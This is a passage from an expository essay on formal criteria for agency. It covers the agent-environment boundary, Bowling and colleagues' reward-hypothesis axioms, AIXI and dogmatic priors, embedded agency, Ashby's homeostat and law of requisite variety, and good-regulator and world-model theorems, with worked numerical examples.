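The test is also very easy for some systems to pass. A rock has one internal state and one output, staying put. If we pair it with a POMDP that has one hidden state and one action, its belief never needs to change and its only action is optimal. We are free to choose the POMDP, just as the freedom to choose a utility function made every deterministic policy a maximiser of expected utility. Biehl and Virgo present their definition as one example of what a formal answer could look like, and it shows what we commit ourselves to when we say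 a machine has beliefs. But excluding rocks requires a further condition on which POMDPs are worth using.

### Where the agent ends

Biehl and Virgo also assume that somebody has already separated the machine from its surroundings. Sutton and Barto do this by counting anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. This usually puts the boundary well inside the body, so a robot's motors and sensors belong to the environment, as do an animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. The boundary marks only the limit of the agent's control, so the agent can still know a great deal about what lies outside it, just as someone may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

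Sutton and Barto also place rewards outside the agent, even when the animal's or robot's own body computes them, because the reward defines the task. If an agent could set its own reward, it could choose the highest number and ignore the task. They advise designers to use the reward to specify what they want, not how to get it, because a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might find ways to capture them and still lose the game.

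The rule is useful to an engineer who already has an agent in mind, but it can't be used to identify one, because it refers to what "the agent" can change. Sutton and Barto do not claim that there is always one correct boundary. A driver's actions could be movements of the steering wheel and pedals, the forces of the tyres on the road, muscle twitches, or decisions about where to go. They ask readers, as an exercise, whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these. A complicated robot may contain several agents, with one agent's decisions forming part of the state that another faces. Abel and colleagues give an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick that a person is holding can count as part of her or as part of her surroundings, depending on what she is doing with it.

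Jiang (2019) shows in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* that where the boundary is drawn affects some of the central quantities of reinforcement learning. Programs that play video games often shrink the screen image before passing it to a neural network. An analyst can treat the shrinking as part of the agent or as part of the environment, and the program runs the same way. But the optimal values will generally differ, because the "state" is the full image in the first case and the shrunken image in the second.

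Moving the boundary between agent and environment can also change the optimal policy. Suppose a robot walks down one of two corridors, each with a coin at the end, and scores 1 if it calls the coin correctly. The north coin shows heads 90% of the time, and the south coin 60%. The robot's camera photographs the coin, but a processing step deletes the photograph before the robot makes its call. If the processing step belongs to the environment, the agent never sees the coin, so its optimal policy is to go north and call heads, with an expected score of 0.9. If the processing step belongs to the agent, the photograph is one of the agent's inputs, so the optimal policy is to take either corridor and call whatever the photograph shows, which always scores 1.

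This example is adapted from one in Jiang's appendix, which shows that copying an expert can be useless. An expert who sees the coin has no reason to prefer the north corridor, so a learner who cannot see the coin would not learn from the expert that going north is better.

The expected return of a fixed policy from given starting conditions does not depend on where the boundary is drawn. A robot that always goes north and calls heads has an average score of 0.9 wherever the boundary lies. But the boundary does affect whether that policy is the best available. The robot is optimal if the processing step lies outside it and falls short by 0.1 if the step lies inside. It could still pass Biehl and Virgo's test with the photograph as an input, but only when paired with a POMDP in which photographs carry no information about coins. Moving the boundary therefore changes the beliefs that an observer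 has to attribute to the robot.

Jiang also describes an extreme boundary that places all of the environment's randomness at the start. Such a boundary is always possible in principle, because a random process can be rewritten as a deterministic one that uses random numbers drawn in advance. The optimal policy at this boundary requires an agent that knows every random outcome before it happens. No real agent could follow that policy, so it would be a poor standard for judging real agents.

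### Which goals can be written as rewards?

Wherever the boundary is drawn, the agent's goal has to take the form of a reward. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis (2004) is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. Whether this is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) treats a goal as a set of preferences over histories, and over lotteries between histories, and works out which preferences a reward can express.

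If the preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, there is a utility u(h) for every history h. One could then define each step's reward as the change in utility it produces. Computing this reward may require remembering the whole history, but reinforcement learning normally uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest observation and action. For these, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Under this axiom, putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and can vary between steps.

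The axiom is easiest to follow when γ(t) is 1. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether Ana goes to a concert or to the dentist, and one of the two, fixed in advance, will begin with a ten-minute wait. The axiom requires her not to care which event has the wait. She faces a 50% chance of waiting either way, and her preference for the concert must not affect how she feels about delaying it.

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ for each step such that

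u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

and the preferred option is always the one with the higher expected u. A constant γ below 1 gives ordinary discounting, and a γ of 1 gives a plain sum of rewards.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had already shown that no Markov reward can express certain tasks, and gave efficient algorithms for checking whether a given task is one of them. Suppose a guard may enter a building by the left or the right door in the morning, but has to leave by the other one in the evening. After a morning on the left, leaving by the right door must earn more, and after a morning on the right, leaving by the left door must earn more. No reward can do both if it depends only on what happens in the evening. This goal violates the fifth axiom. A reward can express it if the state includes the morning's door, but the modeller again has to add that information.

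Some attitudes to risk cause the same problem. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive either 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation enough, it should choose the opposite of what it first received, so that the total is always 1. A Markov reward cannot produce this policy unless the state includes the first amount.

Extra memory does not help with goals that violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Suppose a robot should deliver as many parcels as possible without losing battery charge on average. Plan A delivers one parcel and leaves the charge unchanged. Plan B delivers three but uses one unit of charge, which breaks the rule, so A is better. Plan C delivers nothing and gains one unit. A coin toss between B and C delivers 1.5 parcels and loses no charge on average, while a coin toss between A and C delivers only 0.5 parcels, so the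 toss with B is better. This violates the independence axiom, which requires the toss with A to be better because A is better than B. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that a reward cannot, in general, express the goal of maximising one average while keeping another within a limit.

A later essay, *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means rejecting incomparable and incommensurable goals. Thornley's preferential gap between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album is a case of incomparability. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that their completeness axiom rules out such gaps. Their theorem therefore seems to settle the hypothesis only for people who already accept the axioms, though it shows everyone else exactly what they would have to give up.

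The preferences in the theorem may belong to the agent or to a designer, who may observe things the agent cannot and who rewards it accordingly. A system can therefore maximise reward in pursuit of someone else's goal. The theorem also assumes that the preferences are known, but while a designer can supply them, an observer has to infer them from behaviour.

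## What is AIXI, and could anything physical be it?

The agent in the tiger problem is given a correct model of its environment. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a definition of the best possible agent for cases where no model is given. The only assumption is that the environment follows rules a computer program could carry out. The agent has to learn which program that is while collecting as much reward as it can.

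### Building the agent

After each of AIXI's actions, the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the list of actions and percepts so far. The environment doesn't have to be a Markov process, so the next percept may depend on something that happened a thousand steps ago.

An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each percept, based on the history and the latest action. AIXI considers every computable environment at once. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a slightly larger class, which includes environments whose probabilities a program can only approach from below. In some of these, the percepts may stop, which could represent the agent's death.

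Before the first step, AIXI gives each environment ν a weight of 2^(−K(ν)). K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, so each extra bit halves the weight. The weight equals the probability of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. Ray Solomonoff introduced this universal prior in 1964 to predict sequences, and Hutter added actions and rewards. The prior follows Occam's razor by giving simpler explanations more credence, but complicated ones keep some weight as long as they fit the evidence.

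After each percept, AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. For an agent with a fixed lifetime, this action is

argmaxₐ Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) × [ r + V(hae) ], where ξ(e | h, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ(h) × νᵢ(e | h, a)

The symbols mean the following:

- h is the history so far, a is an action AIXI could take, e is a percept that could follow, and r is the reward in e.
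- νᵢ(e | h, a) is the probability of e in environment i.
- wᵢ(h) is the weight of environment i after history h, rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1.
- ξ(e | h, a) is the weighted average of the environments' probabilities for e.
- V(hae) is the highest total reward AIXI can expect from the remaining steps once a and e have joined the history. AIXI finds it by applying the same formula to the longer history, and it is zero after the last step.
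- argmaxₐ picks the action that makes the rest of the expression largest.

This is the Bellman equation for belief states again, with whole environments in place of hidden states. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write it as one long expression that alternates maxima over actions with sums over percepts until the last step. If the agent has no fixed lifetime, it discounts later rewards instead.

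### A world with two programs

Suppose only two environments are possible, and their shortest programs are 3 bits and 5 bits long. AIXI gives them weights of 2⁻³ = 0.125 and 2⁻⁵ ≈ 0.031, or 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling. Action A gives a reward of 1 in the 3-bit environment and 0 in the 5-bit one. Action B gives 0.5 in the first and 1 in the second. If AIXI has only one choice to make, it chooses A, because A's expected reward is 0.8 and B's is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.

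Now suppose AIXI sees a light flash before it chooses, and a flash has probability 0.1 in the 3-bit environment and 0.9 in the 5-bit one. These are the same numbers as for the thermostat's "cold" reading, so Bayes' rule moves the weights to about 0.31 and 0.69. A is now worth 0.31 and B is worth 0.31 × 0.5 + 0.69 = 0.85, so AIXI chooses B.

AIXI would also give up some reward to find out whether the light flashes. If it can look first, it chooses B after a flash and A otherwise, which earns 0.94 on average. Choosing without looking earns 0.8, so looking is worth up to 0.14.

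### A score for every policy

The same weights can grade agents other than AIXI. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σᵢ 2^(−K(νᵢ)) × V(π, νᵢ)

where V(π, νᵢ) is the total reward that π can expect in environment i. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, which keeps the sum finite without discounting. AIXI has the highest possible score if it uses the same weights as the measure.

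In the two-program world, a policy that always chooses A scores 0.8, one that always chooses B scores 0.6, and one that looks for the flash first scores 0.94 if looking doesn't lower the score. If we count lying still as action A, a rock also scores 0.8, more than a machine that could do either action but always picks B.

Legg and Hutter intended the definition to be this broad. They define an agent as any function from histories to probabilities of actions, and their examples include an algorithm that prints the digits of √e and a person pushing buttons on a keyboard. The measure can therefore be applied only after somebody has identified an agent and its input and output channels.

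Adding a minimum score would not turn the measure into a criterion of agency. Leike and Hutter point out that scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high, because replacing each reward r with 1 − r turns a reward minimiser into a reward maximiser. The policy with the lowest score is therefore an expert at avoiding reward, while a policy that acts at random scores 0.5 under a suitably symmetric prior. Any minimum low enough to count the expert as an agent would also count the random policy as one.

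The measure is also hard to use as a test. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that a computer can calculate it only in the limit of endless computation, and propose an approximation. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that motivates the weights. The weights matter because they can determine which of two policies ranks higher. With equal weights in the two-program world, always choosing B would score 0.75 and always choosing A only 0.5.

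### Why no computer can run it

Calculating ξ exactly requires determining which programs will eventually output a given percept, and no algorithm can do this for every program. A computer can approach ξ from below by running more and more programs for longer and adding the weights of those that have produced the percept. But AIXI has to compare actions, and the highest-ranked action may change when another program produces an output.

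AIXI is not "limit computable", which means that no program, even one that can keep revising its guesses forever, is guaranteed to settle on AIXI's behaviour (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, 2025). A version that accepts any action within a small margin of the best is limit computable, though in general nobody could tell when the guesses had settled.

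Computable policies can still score as close to AIXI as we like. Leike and Hutter prove this with a policy that looks up AIXI's first k actions in a table and then repeats one fixed action forever. If k is large enough, discounting means that later rewards barely affect the score. However, someone has to supply the table. With four possible percepts per step, even the first 20 actions take more than 360 billion entries.

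If physical systems can only carry out computable processes, none of them is AIXI. AIXI can still serve as an ideal for comparing designs, but as a criterion of agency it would exclude every physical system, including people. It would be more reasonable to count anything close enough to AIXI as an agent, though what counts as close depends on the prior.

### Bad priors

The length of a program depends on the programming language. In another language, the programs for the two environments might take 5 and 3 bits instead of 3 and 5. AIXI would then start with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 and choose B without waiting for a flash.

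For prediction, the choice of language matters little in the long run. Leike and Hutter explain that when Solomonoff's method predicts a deterministic computable sequence, the number of mistakes is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, and changing the language changes that complexity by at most a constant. A predictor can correct its mistakes because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, whereas an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it took.

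Leike and Hutter use this difference to make AIXI follow almost any computable policy, even one that does nothing. They construct an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments until the agent deviates from the chosen policy, after which the reward is 0 forever. They give this environment nearly all the prior weight.

Suppose the punishing environment has a weight of about 0.99 and the ordinary mixture has the remaining 0.0099. While AIXI follows the policy, both make the same predictions, so no observation can change their weights. If AIXI departs from the policy, the punishing environment gives a reward of 0 and the ordinary mixture gives at most 1 per step, so the expected reward is at most 0.0099 per step. AIXI therefore keeps following the policy as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.01 per step from doing so. In a task that gives a reward of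 1 for each correctly predicted bit, AIXI could get stuck with a policy that is right one time in three, although tossing a coin would be right half the time.

AIXI updates its beliefs correctly throughout, but it never learns that the punishment is imaginary because finding out seems too risky. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, and show that it can push AIXI's score on an ordinary version of Legg and Hutter's measure arbitrarily close to the minimum. They also show that for any computable policy, including doing nothing, some version of the measure gives it nearly the maximum score.

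The result is even stronger for agents with a fixed lifetime. For any deterministic policy, there is a universal prior under which its actions are the only optimal ones in every situation it can reach. Earlier, choosing a utility function of ones and zeros made any deterministic policy a maximiser. Here the environments determine the rewards, but choosing the prior has the same effect. An observer who may choose any prior can therefore interpret any deterministic policy as AIXI.

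A programming language with this prior built in seems contrived, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural programming language for this purpose. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to single out natural languages by how briefly they can simulate one another, and found that his method gave no solution. Requiring short translations to and from a reference language only moves the problem to the choice of that language. Also, the contrived language in the example above needs only 7 extra bits to run programs from the original one.

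Another reply is to make the agent explore more than seems best given its beliefs. Leike and Hutter discuss a variant called BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the best possible from its current situation, whatever its prior. But it has to try actions that it considers very likely to be disastrous, which few designers would accept. It can also meet the standard by falling into a trap where its actions make no difference, since every action is then optimal.

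### An agent outside its world

AIXI assigns weights to possible environments, none of which contains AIXI itself. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare it to Alexei, a video game player who sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold every possible version of the game in his head. Their other character, Emmy, is "playing real life". She is part of the world she is trying to change, smaller than that world and made of the same materials. She can alter her own mind, and no screen or controller marks the boundary between her and the world.

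A robot running something like AIXI would be part of its environment, like Emmy, but would reason as if it were outside it, like Alexei. It could learn that percepts sometimes stop, but it could not represent the possibility that a hammer blow to its computer would change how it chooses, because AIXI treats its future choices as coming from a policy that nothing in the environment can overwrite. The true environment, which contains the robot's own computer, would also be too large for the robot to model in detail.

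Adding the agent to its own model creates new problems. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. If it is certain that it will take the $5, it assigns zero probability to taking the $10, so calculating the expected reward given that it takes the $10 means dividing by zero.

Using logic instead of probability can be worse. Suppose the agent searches for proofs about its own program and proves "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". It then takes the $5, which makes the statement true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of the statement would make it true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

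AIXI avoids both problems because each program takes AIXI's actions as inputs from outside, and so produces an output for every action, including those AIXI will never take. This sharp boundary between agent and environment makes AIXI unrealistic as a description of anything physical, but it also makes AIXI's choices well defined.

### Putting the agent inside

Hutter and others have tried to make AIXI part of its own world while keeping this advantage. This is hard partly because AIXI's learning guarantees require the true environment to be on its list. If two AIXIs play a game, each is part of the other's environment, and since AIXI is incomputable, neither environment is on the list.

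In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and colleagues added to AIXI's list of hypotheses programs that can consult a "reflective oracle". The oracle answers questions about how programs will behave, including programs that consult the same oracle. A program could ask whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half and then do the opposite, which would make any fixed answer wrong. The oracle therefore answers this question by tossing a fair coin, which makes the probability exactly one half. An AIXI with such an oracle can include other agents like itself among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, partly because some reflective oracles are limit computable, but they see it as a serious limitation that the agent still has unlimited computation.

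Self-AIXI (2023) is a variant of AIXI that is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It predicts its own future actions and looks for the best next action given that prediction. However, it keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, so it learns nothing about similar agents from observing its own behaviour. Theorists have since connected Self-AIXI to empowerment.

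Wyeth and Hutter examine a more direct approach, joint AIXI, which uses Solomonoff's method to predict actions and percepts as a single sequence. They prove that even in an environment where each percept just repeats the agent's last action, some sequences of actions prevent joint AIXI's predictions from ever settling on the rule. These sequences are incomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever produce one itself. If the probabilities for the next symbol are rescaled to add up to 1, it learns any computable deterministic environment.

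Meulemans and colleagues, including Hutter, go further by having agents assign weights to whole universes, each of which generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. To keep self-prediction consistent, they define a predictor that the programs on its own list can query, and prove that one exists. Its predictions converge to the truth in every universe on the list, including universes that contain other agents using the same predictor.

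This changes how the agents treat copies of themselves. Suppose two copies each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 0.6 each if both cooperate and 0.2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats the copy's choice as independent of its own defects, because defecting scores higher whatever the copy does. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues treat their own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. An agent that is certain its copy will match it compares 0.6 with 0.2 and cooperates. Decision theorists have long disputed whether this is rational. Evidential decision theory counts such evidence, while causal decision theory counts only what an action causes.

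Meulemans and colleagues avoid dividing by zero by requiring the agent to give every possible action a nonzero probability. Demski and Garrabrant had warned that the calculation can then still give an unreasonable answer. An agent sure that it always turns left might think it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and so expect turning right to go badly. Meulemans and colleagues prove something similar about their own agents: for any deterministic policy, there are beliefs under which departing from it is evidence of living in a universe with low rewards. Treating the agent as part of the world therefore does not solve the problem of dogmatic priors and, as they acknowledge, may make it worse.

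Recent versions of AIXI can represent themselves and other agents like them, which the original could not, but they do not yet describe an agent smaller than its world. Their agents are also incomputable and must all share one oracle. How an agent could safely rewrite its own goals or decision procedure remains an open question.

They also still begin with a sequence whose symbols somebody has labelled as actions or percepts. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring removed even this labelling in 2012, in a model where the agent is only a collection of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful for understanding intelligence. Orseau and Ring's model also does not specify which bits to call the agent, so an observer still faces the original problem.

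## Is a system that regulates itself or its surroundings an agent?

Cybernetics started from machines that correct their own errors, such as thermostats and homing torpedoes. Its founders hoped to define purpose from the behavior of such machines alone.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, proposed to study any object through its output, meaning the changes it produces in its surroundings, and its input, meaning the outside events that change it. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The essay classifies behaviour in four steps:

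- Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for its output. A thrown stone is passive.
- Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at a goal, which is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation to some other object or event.
- Purposeful behaviour is "teleological" if signals from the goal correct it along the way. A homing torpedo keeps adjusting its course, but a frog striking at a fly cannot adjust once it has started.
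- Teleological behaviour is predictive if the object aims at where the goal will be, as a cat does when it runs ahead of a mouse.

In negative feedback, the gap between the present state and the goal drives behaviour that reduces the gap. Rosenblueth and colleagues argued that all purposeful behaviour needs negative feedback at some point, since even a frog striking at a fly first needs a signal from it.

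A philosopher objected in 1950 that having a purpose cannot consist in being guided by signals from a goal, because people can search for things that do not exist, such as the philosopher's stone, and these send no signals. Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that a scientific notion of purpose has to be recognisable from behaviour, in machines and people alike. A better reply might be that the goal can be a setting inside the system. A thermostat set to 20 degrees still compares each reading with that setting, even when the room is too cold to heat. But identifying the setting means looking inside the system, which the behavioural definition was supposed to avoid.

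A marble in a bowl also looks like it is controlled by negative feedback, because the further it is from the bottom, the harder it is pushed back. But unlike a thermostat, whose sensor can be disconnected from its heater while both still work, the marble has no separate part that measures the error. An observer who sees only a system's behavior cannot tell whether it has such a part.

### The homeostat

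The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby took the goal to be the organism's survival. His essential variables are quantities, such as body temperature and blood sugar, that must stay within limits for the organism to live. Simple feedback protects them only if it is connected the right way round. A thermostat wired backwards drives the temperature further from its target. Ashby called a system ultrastable if it has a second, slower feedback loop that changes the rule by which the system reacts whenever an essential variable leaves its limits, and keeps changing that rule until the variable stays within them.

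Ashby built such a machine, the homeostat, in 1948. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet whose position affected the currents that moved all four magnets. These positions were the essential variables. If a magnet swung too far from the centre, a switch in its unit moved to the next of 25 settings, which Ashby had chosen at random. Each setting gave the incoming currents a different strength and direction, and the four switches together had 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. If Ashby reversed a connection by hand, the magnets swung out and the switches changed settings until a combination brought the magnets back to the centre.

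The homeostat meets the stricter standard of adaptation, which requires a system's rule to change with experience, whereas a thermostat always follows the same rule. However, the homeostat searches blindly for a rule that works. Suppose ten switches have two positions each and only one combination works. Trying whole combinations at random takes 1,024 attempts on average. If each switch stayed in place once it was right, the average would be 20 attempts, even if the machine set the switches one at a time. The homeostat also has no memory of earlier solutions, so it may have to search again when old conditions return.

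### How many responses does a regulator need?

Ashby's law of requisite variety limits what any regulator can achieve. It assumes that if the response stays the same, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

Suppose eight kinds of weather would leave an unheated room at 13, 14, 15, ... or 20 degrees, and a heater adds 4 degrees when it is on. If it comes on in the four coldest kinds of weather, the room ends up at 17, 18, 19 or 20 degrees. No rule with two responses can produce fewer than four outcomes. Two kinds of weather can lead to the same temperature only if the heater is on for one and off for the other, so at most two can share an outcome, and eight kinds of weather need at least 8 / 2 = 4 outcomes. In bits, the disturbances have a variety of 3 and the responses have a variety of 1, so the outcomes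 have a variety of at least 2. Holding the room at a single temperature would take eight responses.

The regulator also needs enough information about the disturbance to select the right response. Eight heater settings are no better than two if the sensor can only distinguish "cold" from "warm". A regulator can reduce the entropy of the outcome by at most the mutual information between the disturbance and the response.

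The law does not apply if the surroundings absorb some of the disturbances. Thick walls might keep the room at the same temperature in several kinds of weather without a regulator, so a steady variable does not prove that something is regulating it.

### Must a good regulator be a model?

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In their setup, a system takes each of its states with a fixed probability. The regulator sees the state and picks a response, possibly at random, and the state and response together determine the outcome. A regulator is good if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome.

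Suppose that in some weather a regulator sometimes brings the room to 19 degrees and sometimes to 20, and that 20 is at least as common overall. Always choosing 20 in that weather would make the temperature more predictable, so the regulator is not optimal. All the responses an optimal regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. We can pick one response for each state, which makes the response a function of the state. Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model of the system.

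This is much less than the title claims. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025) that the theorem covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". If two heater settings both bring the room to 20 degrees, a regulator that chooses between them at random is just as good, but its response is not a function of the state. Richens, Abel and colleagues add in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that the function could be constant, so a regulator that did the same thing in every state could count as a model. Low entropy is also a strange measure of success, because a room always at 5 degrees has as little entropy as one always at 20. And people usually want a model for prediction or inference, but this regulator needs neither because it sees the state directly.

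### The internal model principle

The internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham formulated in 1976, comes closer to the ordinary idea of a model because it is about how the controller changes over time. Suppose the temperature outside follows a daily cycle and a controller holds a room at exactly 20 degrees. The room's temperature never changes, so it carries no information about how much heat the room needs at any moment, and the controller has to produce the daily cycle itself.

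Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out the assumptions behind one general version:

- The environment produces disturbances, and neither the controller nor the room affects it. The controller sees the full state of the room.
- Wherever the whole system starts, it eventually reaches the target states and stays there.
- Once it is there, the controller runs by itself without reacting to the room.
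- Once it is there, each state of the environment occurs together with exactly one state of the whole system.

Under these assumptions, the controller's states follow a simplified version of the environment's sequence of states. Without the last assumption, the controller models the whole system, including itself. Baltieri and colleagues consider the third assumption strong and the fourth hard to motivate. A thermostat violates the third because it never stops reacting to the room, and so does a controller that has to keep correcting for noise.

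They also show that a controller of this kind can be interpreted as having beliefs. Suppose the weather repeats four phases in order: cold and dry, mild and dry, cold and wet, mild and wet. The controller alternates between high and low heat. An observer can interpret it as believing that the weather is in one of the two cold phases when the heat is high, and in one of the two mild phases when the heat is low. These beliefs are sets of possibilities without probabilities, but they update by a version of Bayes' rule for possibilities.

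The observer has to attribute to the controller a crude model of the weather in which either mild phase can follow either cold one. Under that model, noticing rain would not help predict the next phase, so the controller can ignore its observations and still update its beliefs correctly. This is a very limited form of belief, and Baltieri and colleagues conclude that the control theorists' notion of a model is a special case of the Bayesian one.

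### Beliefs for every successful regulator

Virgo and colleagues prove a version of the good regulator theorem that needs far fewer assumptions. Their agent is a machine whose internal state determines its action, and whose state and sensor reading determine its next state. The environment is also deterministic, but the agent's sensors don't have to detect all of it. An observer chooses a "good set" of combined states of agent and environment, such as those in which the temperature of a room, or of an animal that regulates itself, is within some range. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a regulating set, which is a non-empty set of combined states that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

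Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when the heater is off. After each minute, a thermostat turns the heater on if the room is below 20 degrees and off otherwise. If the good set is 18 to 21 degrees, there are several regulating sets. The table shows the largest and the smallest.

| Heater | Temperatures in the largest regulating set | Temperatures in the smallest |
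|---|---|---|
| On | 18, 19, 20 | 19 |
| Off | 19, 20, 21 | 20 |

Each row also gives a possible belief. With the largest set, a thermostat whose heater is on believes that the room is at 18, 19 or 20 degrees. After a minute of heating, the possibilities are 19, 20 and 21. If the sensor then reads "below 20", only 19 is left. The heater stays on, so the belief goes back to 18, 19 or 20. This is less precise than the evidence allows, but Virgo and colleagues let an agent forget information as long as it never rules out a possibility that its evidence leaves open. Biehl and Virgo's POMDP test did not allow such forgetting.

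Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent keeps itself and its environment within a regulating set if and only if the beliefs derived from that set update consistently and always imply that the goal is being met. They conclude that every good regulator can be interpreted as having a model of its environment.

The interpretation is partly up to the observer. With the smallest regulating set, the observer interprets the same thermostat as certain that the room is at 19 degrees whenever the heater is on, and nothing about the thermostat makes either interpretation more correct. The observer also chooses the goal, the boundary and which side to call the agent. The definition of a good regulator is almost symmetric between the two sides, so an observer could also describe the room as regulating the thermostat.

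But not every description fits. If the thermostat is wired backwards, the room leaves the range from 18 to 21 degrees whatever temperature it starts at, so there is no regulating set, and no choice of beliefs can make the thermostat a good regulator with that goal. Virgo and colleagues therefore say that interpretations depend on real patterns in how a system behaves, even though the observer chooses which interpretation to use.

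Virgo and colleagues' theorem also applies to a doorstop, but they call its model trivial because its belief never changes, like that of the rock in Biehl and Virgo's test. A detective is at the other extreme, with beliefs that change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues use this range to explain why researchers can build simple robots that do their tasks with no apparent model. They reject Conant and Ashby's advice to start designing a regulator by building a model.

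Regulation alone therefore seems too weak a criterion for agency, because doorstops meet it. Requiring the system's beliefs to depend on what it senses would exclude them. Virgo and colleagues suggest that what matters is how closely a system is intertwined with its environment, but they do not say how to measure this.

### When must an agent have learned about the world?

Other theorems reach stronger conclusions by assuming that a system succeeds at many tasks instead of one. They concern world models, which here are models that predict what would happen after an action or some other change. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term for many things, including video generators and learned simulators. The theorems also assume a limit on the agent's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible policy. Richens and Everitt (2024),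 in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, vary the environment, while Richens and colleagues vary the goal.

| | Richens and Everitt | Richens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | one decision, which does not affect the relevant part of the environment | goals made up of several steps in a single environment |
| What the agent must cope with | known changes to any variable in the environment | every goal up to a certain number of steps |
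| Limit on regret | expected utility at most δ below the best possible | probability of success at least 1 − δ times the best possible |
| What an outsider can recover | the causes of the utility and their probabilities | the probability of each next state, given the state and action |

The umbrella example shows how Richens and Everitt's method works. With the utilities from that example, taking the umbrella is best if the probability of rain is above 0.4. Suppose we don't know the probability of rain, but we can watch someone who always chooses correctly. We tell her that a machine will make it rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. If she starts taking the umbrella when q passes 1/7, the natural probability of rain must be 0.3, because 1/7 + 6/7 × 0.3 = 0.4.

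Changing a variable reveals what it causes. If someone seeds the clouds, a forecaster should expect more rain, but if someone tampers with the barometer, she should stop relying on it. A forecaster who knew only that low readings go with rain would get the second case wrong. Richens and Everitt prove that the whole causal structure behind the utility can be recovered in almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced environments, such as those where a variable affects how much the utility varies but not its average. When the agent has some regret, the recovered model is approximate and may miss weak causes.

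Richens and colleagues also recover probabilities from the point at which an agent's choice changes. Suppose a button works with probability 0.7, but we don't know this. We ask a robot to press it ten times and to choose in advance between two goals. The first is that the button works at most r times, and the second is that it works more than r times. If r is 6, the second goal has a 65% chance of success. If r is 7, the first goal has a 62% chance. A robot that always chooses the more likely goal therefore switches between r = 6 and r = 7, which tells us that the probability is about 0.7.

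For an imperfect robot, the switch is a less precise guide. If p is the true probability and the robot meets the standard for goals of up to n steps, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and 0.02 for goals of 1,001. Even when δ is high, the model is accurate if the goals are long enough. By contrast, an agent that only pursues immediate results can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

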